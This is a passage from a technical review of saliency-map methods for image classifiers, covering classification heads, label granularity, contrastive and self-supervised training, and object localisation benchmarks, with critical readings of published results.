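Oh and Noh tested the maps by multiplying each photograph by its map and measuring the average drop in confidence. A smaller drop is better. They used photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models. The table gives results for three of their five methods. Layer-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that uses the positive part of the gradient at each position separately.

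| Network and method | Birds, softmax head | Birds, sigmoid head | Cars, softmax head | Cars, sigmoid head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CAM | 45.4% | 37.2% | 31.5% | 43.6% |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 38.9% | 35.7% | 56.1% | 10.0% |
| VGG-16, Layer-CAM | 37.2% | 41.6% | 47.5% | 10.5% |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 44.2% | 13.9% | 48.9% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 46.4% | 19.1% | 29.5% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50, Layer-CAM | 43.7% | 19.1% | 22.6% | 3.7% |

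Some of these gains are very large, but the average drop got worse in 3 of the 20 comparisons. The largest reversal was CAM with VGG-16 on cars, where the average drop rose by 12 points. Oh and Noh mention the two smaller reversals and call them minor. Their conclusion that the method works "without exception or trade-offs" contradicts their own figures.

Removing negative weights could account for part of the gain. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) finds that keeping only the positive gradients in Grad-CAM improves its score on a similar measure by 16% and 25% in two comparisons. Oh and Noh do not list a softmax head without its negative weights, but their ResNet-50 results contain an equivalent. That network has a linear head, so the gradient is the same at every position, and Layer-CAM on the softmax head amounts to Grad-CAM without the negative weights.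 On birds, this lowers the average drop from 46.4% to 43.7%, and the sigmoid head then lowers it to 19.1%. On cars, the average drop falls from 29.5% to 22.6% and then to 3.7%. Removing negative weights therefore explains about a tenth of the improvement on birds and a quarter on cars, and the rest comes with the new head.

The rest of the gain may come from how Oh and Noh measured confidence rather than from better maps. They refer only to the "target class score" and do not specify whether it is the softmax or the sigmoid output. Suppose that masking a photograph of a car lowers the probability of its class from 0.9 to 0.1. The softmax output then drops by 89%, while the output of a perfectly trained balanced sigmoid head with 196 classes would drop by only 4%, from 0.999 to 0.956. If they scored the new maps with the sigmoid head and the old ones with the softmax head, much of the gain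 could appear without any change in the maps. If they used the softmax output for both, the gain comes from the maps.

Average drop is a poor measure in either case because it favours wide maps, and Oh and Noh describe their maps as covering more of the object. They also report the share of images for which the model's confidence rises after masking, which has the same weakness. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) shows that a fake map covering everything except one corner pixel gets nearly ideal scores on both measures. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures on artificial images of shapes, where the correct map is known because the background cannot help with the classification. Average drop agreed least with the correct maps, both on these images and on a second artificial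 dataset of birds.

### Finding the whole object

The localisation results don't require choosing which head's confidence to use, since they compare the maps with boxes and outlines. The improvements are also much more modest. On ImageNet, MaxBoxAccV2 rose for all six combinations of network and method, but by only 0.3 to 1.5 points in five of them. The exception was Grad-CAM on VGG-16, which rose from 52.5% to 60.2%, catching up with plain CAM on that network. On OpenImages, where the annotations are outlines, four combinations improved by 1.1 to 1.9 points, but Grad-CAM got slightly worse on ResNet-50 and on a third network, InceptionV3.

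An ablation in Oh and Noh shows that the sigmoid loss alone did not produce the gains for CAM. With its negative weights left in, the sigmoid head localised objects worse than the softmax head, scoring 55.2% against 60.0% on VGG-16 and 55.8% against 63.5% on ResNet-50. Removing the negative weights raised its scores to 60.3% and 64.7%. A softmax head might also have gained from this step, but the ablation doesn't include that comparison. The sigmoid head helped with its negative weights in place only for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, where it raised the score from 52.5% to 58.5%.

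### Which head the map explains

A map from the second head explains why that head would assign "junco" a high probability. The prediction comes from the first head, which may weight the same features differently.

In the junco example, snow makes "junco" less probable in the softmax head. Suppose the sigmoid head has learned junco weights of 3 for the bird and −1 for the snow. Setting the negative weight to zero gives a map of (6, 6, 0, 0), which is entirely on the bird. This map is highly plausible, but it doesn't show that snow affected the prediction. If the softmax head instead treated snow as evidence for "junco" and the sigmoid head did not, the map would not show this shortcut, even though the softmax head is the classifier people use.

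The two heads probably agree often because they share a backbone, but Oh and Noh do not measure how often, and they do not report the sigmoid head's accuracy. Disagreement between the heads hardly matters for finding objects, since whether a box is correct does not depend on which head produced it. For auditing a classifier, it is safer to have the sigmoid head also make the prediction, as Gairola and colleagues did with their probes. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points on their ordinary ResNet-50 backbones.

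## Why saliency maps cover parts of objects, and how label detail changes this

Changing the head's loss improved box scores by only a point or two in most of Oh and Noh's tests. This may be partly because a classifier can usually identify an object from part of it, and a new head on the same features does little to change that. In Zhou and colleagues' class activation maps, the highest values for "briard" (a dog breed) and "hen" were on the animal's head, and those for "barbell" were on the plates.

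Once a network can classify its training images confidently from one part of an object, cross-entropy does little to make it learn other parts. Suppose the bill alone brings the probability of "junco" to 0.99. The derivative for the junco logit is then −0.01, about a thirtieth of its size in the earlier training step, where the probability was 0.67. Even if the wings are just as good a cue, little loss remains to strengthen the network's use of them. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. If every cat in the training set has visible whiskers and no dog does, a network that detects whiskers can classify every training image correctly without learning about ears or tails.

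Some parts of an object also separate the classes better than others. A junco's feet look much like a chickadee's, so training does little to strengthen the features that detect feet.

### Average and max pooling

Zhou and colleagues argue that the pooling step affects how much of an object a network learns to use. A four-cell junco map with a value of 8 on the bill and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 2 and a maximum of 8. If the network also learns to respond to the body with a value of 4, the mean rises to 3 but the maximum stays at 8. Average pooling therefore encourages the network to use a second useful part, while max pooling depends only on the strongest response.

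They tested this by training GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with each kind of pooling on ImageNet. A prediction counted as correct only if both its class and bounding box were right. With one guess per image, the error was 56.4% for average pooling and 57.8% for max pooling. With five guesses, it was 43.0% and 45.3%. These differences are small, and some of each comes from classification, where the max-pooling network was also 0.6 to 0.7 points worse.

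Average pooling allows wider maps but doesn't require them. As the earlier four-cell maps showed, a stronger response to the bill or the snow can raise the mean as much as a response to the body.

### What image labels leave undetermined

Weakly supervised object localisation is the task of finding objects after training only on image labels. Researchers in this field derive boxes and outlines from saliency maps, so they have studied partial coverage more than anyone else.

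Image labels alone are not always enough to separate an object from its background, as Choe, Oh and colleagues show with photographs of ducks in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020). They treat each patch of an image as a cue and score it by the probability that an image containing that cue has the label "duck". Suppose 70% of the photographs with water are of ducks, but only 40% of those with webbed feet are, because geese and gulls have webbed feet too. Any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water. Even for a model that estimates the probabilities perfectly, a threshold can separate the object from the background only if every cue on the object scores at least as high as every cue in the background.

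Choe and colleagues suggest changing the data, for instance by adding photographs of water without ducks. Changing the labels can have a similar effect. If researchers merge ducks, geese and gulls into one class, nearly every photograph with webbed feet belongs to it. Webbed feet then predict the class better than water does, provided that enough photographs outside the class also show water, for instance with boats or swimmers.

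### The same photographs with coarser labels

In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022) measured how object localization changes when only the level of detail in the labels varies. They built a dataset, iNatLoc500, from photographs on iNaturalist, a citizen-science platform. It has 138,000 training images of 500 animal species and another 25,000 images with hand-checked boxes for validation and testing.

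Biological taxonomy gives each photograph seven labels: species, genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom. Every photograph has the same kingdom label, animal, so only the other six levels are usable for training. ImageNet would have been less suitable because categories at the same depth of its hierarchy can differ greatly in how specific they are.

Cole and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the labels of one level. They computed a CAM for each test image, drew a box from it and scored the boxes with MaxBoxAccV2. They repeated this for each level, retuning only the learning rate. They also tested several methods meant to widen the map during training, including hide-and-seek, which removes random patches from the training images, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels.

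| Training labels | Number of classes | CAM | Hide-and-seek | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 500 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| Genus | 317 | 62.7 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| Family | 184 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 63.7 |
| Order | 61 | 65.4 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Class | 18 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Phylum | 5 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 61.1 |

Switching from species to order labels raised the score by 5.1 points for CAM (before rounding) and 6.6 for CutMix. Cole and colleagues retrained CAM five times at each label level and found standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Training for ten epochs instead of two raised the scores but did not change the pattern.

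Coarser labels also reduced the amount of data needed. With 50 photographs from each of the 184 families, 9,200 in all, CAM matched the score it usually gets with species labels on the full training set. This took about one-fifteenth as many labels, and a family is probably easier to identify than a species.

At the phylum level, localisation got much worse but classification accuracy did not. Accuracy generally rose as the labels became coarser. A network can therefore classify phyla very accurately even when its saliency maps locate the animal poorly.

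Coarser labels also improved results on two other datasets, by 4.4 points on CUB, which contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and by 4.3 points on a set of aircraft whose labels range from the exact variant to the manufacturer. They did not help on ImageNet, which Cole and colleagues attribute to its inconsistent hierarchy. Another possible explanation is that most ImageNet classes are already fairly coarse, which would leave less to gain from merging them.

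### Box size and background

Cole and colleagues divided the area of each predicted box by the area of the true one, and found that with species labels the predicted boxes were typically larger than the animals. The boxes shrank towards the correct size as the labels became coarser. Many researchers have assumed instead that finer labels lead to smaller boxes, because telling similar species apart depends on small details.

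Cole and colleagues also divided each map's total value inside the true box by its total value outside it, which helps explain the gain. The median of this ratio rose as the labels became coarser, then fell sharply at the phylum level. So coarser labels seem to have helped mainly by moving the maps off the background, rather than by spreading them over more of the animal. At the coarsest levels, the maps also split into many separate regions. Cole and colleagues suggest that the phylum-level network relied on general properties of the scene, such as land or water.

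They do not explain why the background should matter less at intermediate levels. One possibility is that many species each live in a single habitat, so the background is a good cue for the species. An order contains species from many habitats, which makes the background less informative. The background may become more informative again at the phylum level because some phyla live mostly in the sea. Testing this explanation would require photographs of the same animals on different backgrounds.

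A species-level classifier could produce oversized boxes even if it relies mostly on the head, so the result about box size doesn't show that such classifiers use the whole animal. Box size depends on the threshold as well as the map, and Cole and colleagues used whichever threshold gave the most correct boxes. If a map peaks sharply on the head, the threshold must be low for the box to cover the body, and a low threshold also lets in background.

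### Coarser training and summed maps

A different way to use groups of classes is to train on fine labels and add up the maps afterwards. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, did this with a network designed for it, called CALM. At each position $z$ of the feature grid, CALM estimates the class probabilities $p(y|x,z)$ and the probability $p(z|x)$ that the deciding cue is at that position. The prediction is the sum

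$$p(y|x) = \sum_z p(y|x,z)\,p(z|x)$$

and the map for class $y$ shows the individual terms. Since these are probabilities, adding a constant to every logit does not change the map. The terms can also be added across classes. For a photograph of an Afghan hound, the sum over ImageNet's 116 dog classes gives the probability that the cue is at $z$ and that the class is some kind of dog.

The map for "Afghan hound" covered only part of the dog. The sum over all the dog classes covered the whole dog, because the maps for different breeds mark different parts. The sum over all 1,000 classes also included pixels outside the dog. CALM's design lowers accuracy, which fell from 74.5% to 70.4% on ImageNet.

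On CUB, summing over all 200 bird classes raised CALM's MaxBoxAccV2 from 52.5 to 65.4 and ordinary CAM's from 61.1 to 63.4. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues hand-picked groups of classes that share the same body parts or components. Summing within these groups raised CALM's score only from 62.5 to 62.8 and lowered CAM's from 62.4 to 60.6, according to the supplement to *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*.

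These scores also depend on details of training. A second version of CALM, which directly maximises the probability of the correct class, scored 61.3 on CUB before summing. Kim and colleagues' formulas give both versions the same gradient, so the gap of almost nine points between them presumably comes from numerical details or tuning.

Cole and colleagues used the same photographs to compare training on group labels with averaging a species-trained network's CAMs over all the species in each genus, family and so on. Averaging lowered the score from 60.2 to 59.8 for genera, 55.0 for orders and 40.1 for phyla. The phylum score was below the 42.8 they got by placing the same blob in the centre of every image. Training on order labels instead raised the score to 65.4.

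Averaging performs worse because it leaves the network unchanged. For a group $S$ of classes, the average of their CAMs is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c \in S} w_c \cdot f(x,y) = \bar w_S \cdot f(x,y)$$

which is the map for their average weight vector. It can only recombine features that the network learned for telling species apart, including any that respond to habitats. Averaging may also cancel much of what the head has learned, since its updates under gradient descent sum to zero over all the classes. That can't be the whole explanation, however, because CAM improved slightly on CUB when Kim and colleagues summed over every class.

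Training on coarser labels changes the features themselves. In the earlier example with junco, chickadee and truck, part of the gradient pushed the features along the difference between the two birds' weights. If "bird" replaces both labels, that part disappears and leaves

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial h} = p_{\text{truck}}\,(w_{\text{bird}} - w_{\text{truck}})$$

Training now strengthens whatever separates birds from trucks, which could well include feathers and wings. It no longer favours the bill or the snow for separating juncos from chickadees. One small cue may still be enough to separate the classes, though, as the whiskers example shows.

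### Fine labels and rarer features

Other research finds that networks learn better features from fine labels. Chen and colleagues trained one network to separate fruit from vegetables and another to recognise 17 kinds of fruit and vegetable. The 17-class network scored 93.2% at telling fruit from vegetables, compared with 89.7% for the two-class network. The gains on their other datasets were smaller, with almost none on CIFAR-100.

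The detail in the labels has to be meaningful to improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training on ten classes raised accuracy from 98.4% to 99.2% on the task of telling animals from vehicles. When Chen and colleagues randomised the fine labels with a probability of 10%, accuracy fell to 98.1%, so the extra outputs alone do not produce the benefit.

Hong, Cui and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network on artificial images in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024). Each image consists of patches that contain a feature common to the whole coarse class, a feature specific to the subclass, or noise. If "dog" has ten equally frequent breeds, the common feature appears in every dog image and each breed's feature in only a tenth of them. A network trained on the label "dog" learns the common feature well but not the rarer ones. With breed labels, each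 breed's feature appears throughout its own class, so the network learns both kinds and does better on hard test images, which lack the common feature.

This can be compatible with the results on iNatLoc500, because accuracy and map coverage are different things. A backbone may have features for a dog's ears, muzzle, coat and tail, while the classification head uses mostly the curly coat for "poodle" and the long ears for "basset". Each map then covers only a few of the parts the backbone encodes. Kim and colleagues' sums over dog classes are consistent with this. A coarsely trained network might have only one strong feature for dogs, but if that feature is fur, the map will cover most of the animal.

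Rare features may also lie outside the object. If a dataset shows one species of fish mostly on reefs, species labels make coral as regular a cue within that class as fin shape. The proof by Hong and colleagues does not cover this case, because every useful feature in their images belongs to the class.

### Methods that widen the map

Most attempts to cover the whole object keep the labels and change the training. Hide-and-seek sometimes removes a bird's head from the image, so the network has to recognise the bird from what remains. Other methods erase the regions that currently produce the network's strongest response. If such training widens a map, the wider map may be faithful, because the network may have learned to use more of the bird. But Yang, Kim and colleagues point out in *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2019) that erasing can leave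 no useful part of the object, and the maps then tend to highlight background common to the class.

Their own method combines the maps of several classes from one network. On ImageNet, they take the map of the most likely class and subtract the maps of the ten least likely ones. They observed that the maps of very unlikely classes tend to be high on the background and low on the object, so subtracting them suppresses the background. With a VGG network, this lowered the share of images with a wrong class or box from 57.2% to 51.8% and left the classification error at 33.4%.

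Yang and colleagues then tested the component maps separately on a version of the network with extra layers that relate distant positions. On ImageNet, the map of the most likely class alone gave an error of 54.2%, while the map of the least likely class, with its sign reversed, gave 52.3%. The second map located the object more often even though it contained no evidence for the predicted class. On CUB, the map of the most likely class did better, with an error of 50.6% compared with 52.7%.

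Subtracting one class's map from another's cancels any weight vector that all classes share, but adding one map and subtracting ten leaves that vector in the result with a weight of −9. The combined map may still locate objects well, but it is harder to interpret as a reason for the prediction.

Many reported improvements in this field came from tuning. Published accuracy for getting both the class and the box right had risen from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues tested CAM and five later methods with 30 random settings each and the same annotated images for choosing among them. Across three datasets and three architectures, CAM averaged 63.8. The best later method, hide-and-seek, averaged 64.0, and the worst was about a point below CAM.

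The threshold explains much of the discrepancy. Researchers often drew boxes at a fixed threshold, usually the 20% that Zhou and colleagues used. Erasing spreads the map out, which changes the box at that threshold and can raise the score. When Choe and colleagues used the best threshold for each method, the advantage of erasing mostly disappeared. They did not test the combined maps of Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also drew their boxes with a simple threshold, so using the best threshold for each method might reduce their gains as well.

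Cole and colleagues also found that no later method beat CAM by more than half a point on iNatLoc500 with species labels. Changing the labels therefore had about ten times the effect of choosing the best method. Using a few bounding boxes had an even larger effect. An object detector trained on 25 annotated images per species scored 83.6, compared with 66.7 for the best result from coarse labels.

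All the methods in these comparisons used some boxes for tuning. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that localisation drops significantly when researchers choose the model using only class labels and the threshold using only the image. They recommend automatically generated boxes as a substitute. Choosing the level of the labels has the same problem. Without boxes, a researcher using iNatLoc500 would see classification accuracy improve towards the phylum level and might pick one of the worst levels for localisation.

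### Decision basis and object extent

Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, object to how localisation research treats a partial map as a fault. They argue that a saliency map is supposed to show what a classifier based its decision on, which may be only part of the object. A map that marks just a bird's belly can be faithful to the classifier but useless as an outline of the bird. They add that a training loss that rewards fuller coverage may produce better outlines, but it does so by changing how the classifier decides.

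Somani and Prasad measured this gap by comparing maps with outlines from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. On the VOC2012 photographs, Grad-CAM covered 50–60% of the object on average. They also report an average overlap of 0.70 between Grad-CAM and the human-drawn outlines. For the same map and outline, overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) is never greater than coverage, so the two figures must come from different maps or outlines. The thresholds and the outlines may both have differed, so the exact coverage is uncertain.

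An experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the objection more directly. They used the part annotations in CUB to find 191 pairs of bird classes that differ in at most three body parts. The fish crow and the Brandt cormorant, for example, differ in the head and the wings. For each pair, they subtracted one class's map from the other's and measured how well the difference picked out those parts. CALM did this better than CAM, with an average precision of 34.3% against 29.6%, but the same version of CALM had scored much worse than CAM at drawing boxes around birds, 52.5 against 61.1.

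Comparing maps with the part annotations tests only plausibility, but Kim and colleagues also blurred the most salient pixels and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from blurring random pixels. CALM's maps did better than CAM's on this test too, though by a smaller margin on ImageNet.

A partial map can still be wrong. If a map covers only the junco's head, one can paint over the rest of the bird and measure the change in score. A large drop would mean that the map left out evidence the network was using. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the head and the wings might each be enough on their own, in which case removing either one would change little. Removing them separately and then together would show whether this is the case.

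Whether coarser labels are an improvement also depends on what the map is for. Someone who only needs a box around a junco can train a network on order labels and use its maps. But juncos and chickadees belong to the same order, so those maps cannot show why another network predicted "junco" rather than "chickadee". They may cover a back and wings that did not affect that prediction.

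## Saliency after contrastive, self-supervised and image-text training

A network trained on orders instead of species still learns to predict classes, but several widely used training methods drop that task. Supervised contrastive and triplet losses use labels only to decide which photographs should have similar features. Self-supervised methods use no labels, and CLIP and its successors learn from captions. None of these methods produces a logit for "junco" by itself, so a saliency map for "junco" needs either a classification head added after training or text that takes the head's place.

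### Labels that only mark images as alike

In supervised contrastive training, the network turns each photograph $i$ into an embedding $u_i$, a list of numbers scaled to length one. The inner product $u_i \cdot u_j$ then measures how similar two photographs are. With $A(i)$ for all the other photographs, $P(i)$ for those with the same label as $i$, and $\tau$ for a temperature, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SCL}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(u_i\cdot u_a/\tau)}$$

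This loss is cross-entropy with photographs in place of classes. For photograph $i$, the softmax gives each other photograph $j$ a share $q_{ij}$, and the target divides 1 equally among those with the same label as $i$. The derivative with respect to a similarity is again prediction minus target, divided by $\tau$.

Suppose a junco photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to another junco, 0.6 to a chickadee and 0.1 to a truck. At $\tau = 0.07$, the three shares are 0.946, 0.054 and 0.00004. Training pushes the chickadee away about 1,300 times as hard as the truck, so this loss, like cross-entropy, mostly builds features that separate similar classes. Unlike cross-entropy, it also pulls all the junco photographs together. A cue that appears in only some of them makes them less alike, so the loss should favour cues that they all share, including snow if it is behind every junco.

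The triplet loss compares three photographs at a time: an anchor $x$, a positive $x_+$ with the same label and a negative $x_-$ with a different one. With $f$ for the embedding and $\alpha$ for a margin,

$$L_{\text{TL}} = \sum \max\big\{0,\ \|f(x)-f(x_+)\|^2 - \|f(x)-f(x_-)\|^2 + \alpha\big\}$$

In the example, the squared distances from the first junco are 0.4 to the other junco and 0.8 to the chickadee. With a margin of 0.3, the loss is zero, so the network learns nothing from this triplet. Training therefore depends on finding negatives that produce a nonzero loss. The usual choice is "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin (here, at squared distances between 0.4 and 0.7).

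### Contrastive losses compared with cross-entropy

Arrighi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs in 50 classes with detailed object outlines. They used cross-entropy (CE), supervised contrastive loss (SCL) and triplet loss, with five runs for each. After contrastive training, they froze the backbone and trained a linear head on its features, so that Grad-CAM had a logit to explain.

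They also used Eigen-CAM, which needs no head. Its map is the single pattern over positions that best reconstructs the whole feature grid. The map shows where the features are strong, whether or not they affect the predicted class.

The table gives their results. The deletion test removes the most salient pixels first. The two similarity rows use SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical images. One row compares maps before and after adding slight noise to the photograph, and the other compares the map for the predicted class with the map for another class chosen at random.

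| Measure | Dataset | Grad-CAM: CE | SCL | Triplet | Eigen-CAM: CE | SCL | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| | ImageNet-S50 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Similarity after noise (higher) | CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | ImageNet-S50 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
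| Similarity between classes (lower) | CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.001 | – | – | – |
| | ImageNet-S50 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 | – | – | – |
| Entropy of the map (lower) | CIFAR-10 | 6.81 | 6.39 | 6.71 | 6.15 | 6.00 | 6.05 |
| | ImageNet-S50 | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 | 9.66 | 9.40 | 10.04 |
| Peak on the object (higher) | ImageNet-S50 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Share of the map on the object (higher) | ImageNet-S50 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

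Supervised contrastive training scored better than cross-entropy on deletion, stability and entropy, on both datasets and with both kinds of map. An entropy of 10.20 is equivalent to a map spread evenly over 54% of the photograph, and 9.70 to one spread over 33%. The triplet loss also did well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-S50 it had worse deletion scores than cross-entropy, and its Eigen-CAM maps were less stable and more spread out.

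On ImageNet-S50, the Grad-CAM maps of the contrastive networks differed less from class to class. This could be a side effect of compactness. If a network's strong features are all in a few cells over the bird, the map for any class has to fall mostly on those cells. On CIFAR-10, the similarities were too close to zero to draw much from.

Arrighi and colleagues consider the comparison with object outlines too noisy to interpret because the scores have very large standard deviations, such as 0.84 ± 0.37 for the peak test. Their table describes these as deviations over five runs, but they appear to be deviations between images. Each image scores either 1 or 0 on this test, and such scores with a mean of 0.84 always have a standard deviation of 0.37. The other five peak scores fit the same formula to within rounding. If the deviations are between images, the uncertainty of the mean is much smaller,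 about 0.01 for 1,000 images, and the triplet network's drop to 0.67 is almost certainly real. The comparison between cross-entropy and supervised contrastive loss does seem inconclusive, since the contrastive network had a larger share of the map on the object with Grad-CAM and a smaller share with Eigen-CAM. The paper's closing claim that contrastive training improves agreement with the outlines has little support.

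The deletion scores are ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network gained 0.10 with both Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM, although Eigen-CAM ignores the class. Contrastive training may concentrate the features on the regions that decide the class, or the contrastive network's confidence may fall faster whichever pixels are deleted. Deleting pixels in random order would help separate these explanations, but the results include no such baseline.

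The loss was not the only difference in training. The supervised contrastive networks trained on photographs with random colour changes and, on ImageNet-S50, random blur, while the cross-entropy networks had only crops and flips. Training on altered photographs could by itself make a map more stable under noise. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training also ran for 500 epochs instead of 200. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was nearly equal (95.3% for cross-entropy, 94.8% for supervised contrastive and 94.7% for triplet loss), but on ImageNet-S50 it was 89.2%, 85.9% and 82.6%, in the same order. Cross-entropy also trained the head together with the backbone. Freezing the cross-entropy backbone and training a new head on it, with the recipe used for the other networks, would have removed that difference.

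### Training without labels

Self-supervised methods replace labels with altered copies of the same photograph. In instance discrimination, every photograph is its own class. If $v_i$ is the embedding of photograph $i$ and $\tilde v$ that of a randomly cropped and recoloured copy, the probability that the copy came from photograph $i$ is

$$P(i\,|\,\tilde x) = \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot \tilde v/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(v_j\cdot \tilde v/\tau)}$$

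and training minimises $-\log P(i|\tilde x)$. On ImageNet, $n$ is about 1.28 million. MoCo is a contrastive method of this type. DINO uses self-distillation instead: a student network sees one crop of a photograph and learns to match a teacher's output for another crop, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's own earlier weights.

When a network is trained on class labels, snow stops helping it recognize a junco once enough other classes also have snowy photographs. Snow remains useful in instance discrimination because two crops of one photograph often share the same snowbank, and its exact shape helps to distinguish that photograph from a million others. *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) similarly suggests that category labels drive a network to find objects, because different categories share backgrounds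 such as grass and sky.

"Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning" examined three early contrastive models, InstDisc, CMC and MoCo, by training a linear classifier on each and computing input gradients. In many of the photographs these models misclassified, the gradients spread over the background, and the photographs with the most similar features matched mainly in their backgrounds. The supervised network's gradients were on the objects. Pasting roughly cut-out objects onto new backgrounds during training raised accuracy by 2% to 6%. This supports the paper's diagnosis that the contrastive models' features depended too much on the background, although it had looked for the pattern specifically among misclassified photographs.

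Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared a supervised ResNet-50 with 13 self-supervised ones by sliding a patch over each picture and measuring how much the features changed when it covered each pixel. They then recorded the share of the resulting map that was above its own mean. The supervised network was sensitive to smaller regions. On an example from an aircraft dataset, its map highlighted mainly the sky, while the self-supervised networks' maps highlighted the aircraft.

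Ericsson and colleagues think this explains why the supervised features did poorly at telling aircraft models apart, but their own accuracy figures make that doubtful. With a linear classifier, the supervised network scored 43.6% on aircraft, and eight of the 13 self-supervised networks scored lower. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the supervised network scored highest, at 83.5%.

The two studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues mapped a class score, while Ericsson and colleagues mapped changes in the features as a whole. Covering the sky may change features that no class depends on. The networks also differed in augmentation and training length, which Ericsson and colleagues could not control because they used published weights.

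Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*, applied the same label-free saliency method to a supervised and a self-supervised network. On a picture of a gymnast, the supervised network's map covered the gymnast and the balance beam, while the self-supervised network's map also covered the crowd in the background. They explain this much as Zhao and colleagues would, by saying that the crowd helps to distinguish this picture from all the others. This is only one picture, but the saliency method did not cause the difference, because it was the same for both networks.

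The choice of saliency method can matter a great deal. Bouayed and colleagues developed an alternative to Eigen-CAM that decomposes the feature grid without flattening it first. On five self-supervised networks, it raised the overlap with object outlines by 6 to 14 points without changing the weights. They warn that Eigen-CAM can mislead because it leaves out regions the network relies on.

### Finding objects from features alone

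Much of the evidence that self-supervised networks can locate objects comes from object discovery, which draws a box around an object without using class labels. *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (Siméoni, Puy and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called LOST. It compares image patches using their keys, one of the three vectors that an attention layer computes for each patch. Two patches count as similar if the inner product of their keys is positive. LOST picks the patch with the fewest similar patches as a seed, assuming that an object covers less of the image than the background does. It then adds similar patches to the seed and draws a box around the connected region. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box by more than 50%.

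With a small DINO transformer, LOST found an object in 61.9% of the photographs in VOC2007, a standard detection dataset, and in 50.7% to 64.0% across three datasets. With DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the figure was 16.9%. Siméoni and colleagues say they can't tell whether the loss or DINO's stronger augmentation caused the gap.

The architecture also affects the score. On ResNet-50, the gap nearly disappears, with DINO at 36.8% and supervised training at 33.5%. A supervised VGG16, an older convolutional network, did better than either at 42.0%, so training on labels does not always lead to the very low score of the supervised transformer. LOST was also built around DINO's keys. Using DINO's queries, another of the three vectors, lowered its score from 61.9% to 30.8%, so a supervised transformer might do better with a method designed for its own features.

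Not all of the latest self-supervised backbones find objects well either. *DINOv3* (2025) compares current models using TokenCut, which divides a graph of similar patches into object and background. The table shows the share of VOC2007 photographs with a correct box and the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on the same backbone.

| Backbone | Trained on | Correct boxes | ImageNet accuracy |
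|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images | 66.1% | 88.4% |
| DINO (small) | images | 61.1% | not given |
| DINOv2 | images | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Web-DINO | images | 26.1% | 85.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 20.5% | 89.1% |
| PEcore | images and text | 14.2% | 89.3% |

The two models trained on text have the highest accuracy and the fewest correct boxes. But Web-DINO, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on images, scores far below the small original DINO, so training without labels does not guarantee good boxes. A model trained on text can still produce good boxes if it has other training too. PEspatial, a relative of PEcore that also learned from a segmentation model, scores 51.2%. The comparison includes no backbone trained on class labels, so it provides no new evidence about the result for DeiT.

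Artefacts may account for a good part of these differences. In some large transformers, a few patches develop outlier features that have little to do with the image content at their position. Registers, which are extra tokens that correspond to no place in the image, can absorb these features. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds a register to DINOv2 without retraining it and reports that its LOST score rises by about 21 points, more than many of the gaps between training objectives. *DADO* (2025), an object discovery method, uses the original DINO because its attention maps follow objects more faithfully, and attributes the difference to the registers in DINOv2. The register experiment is better evidence because it compares the same network with and without the change.

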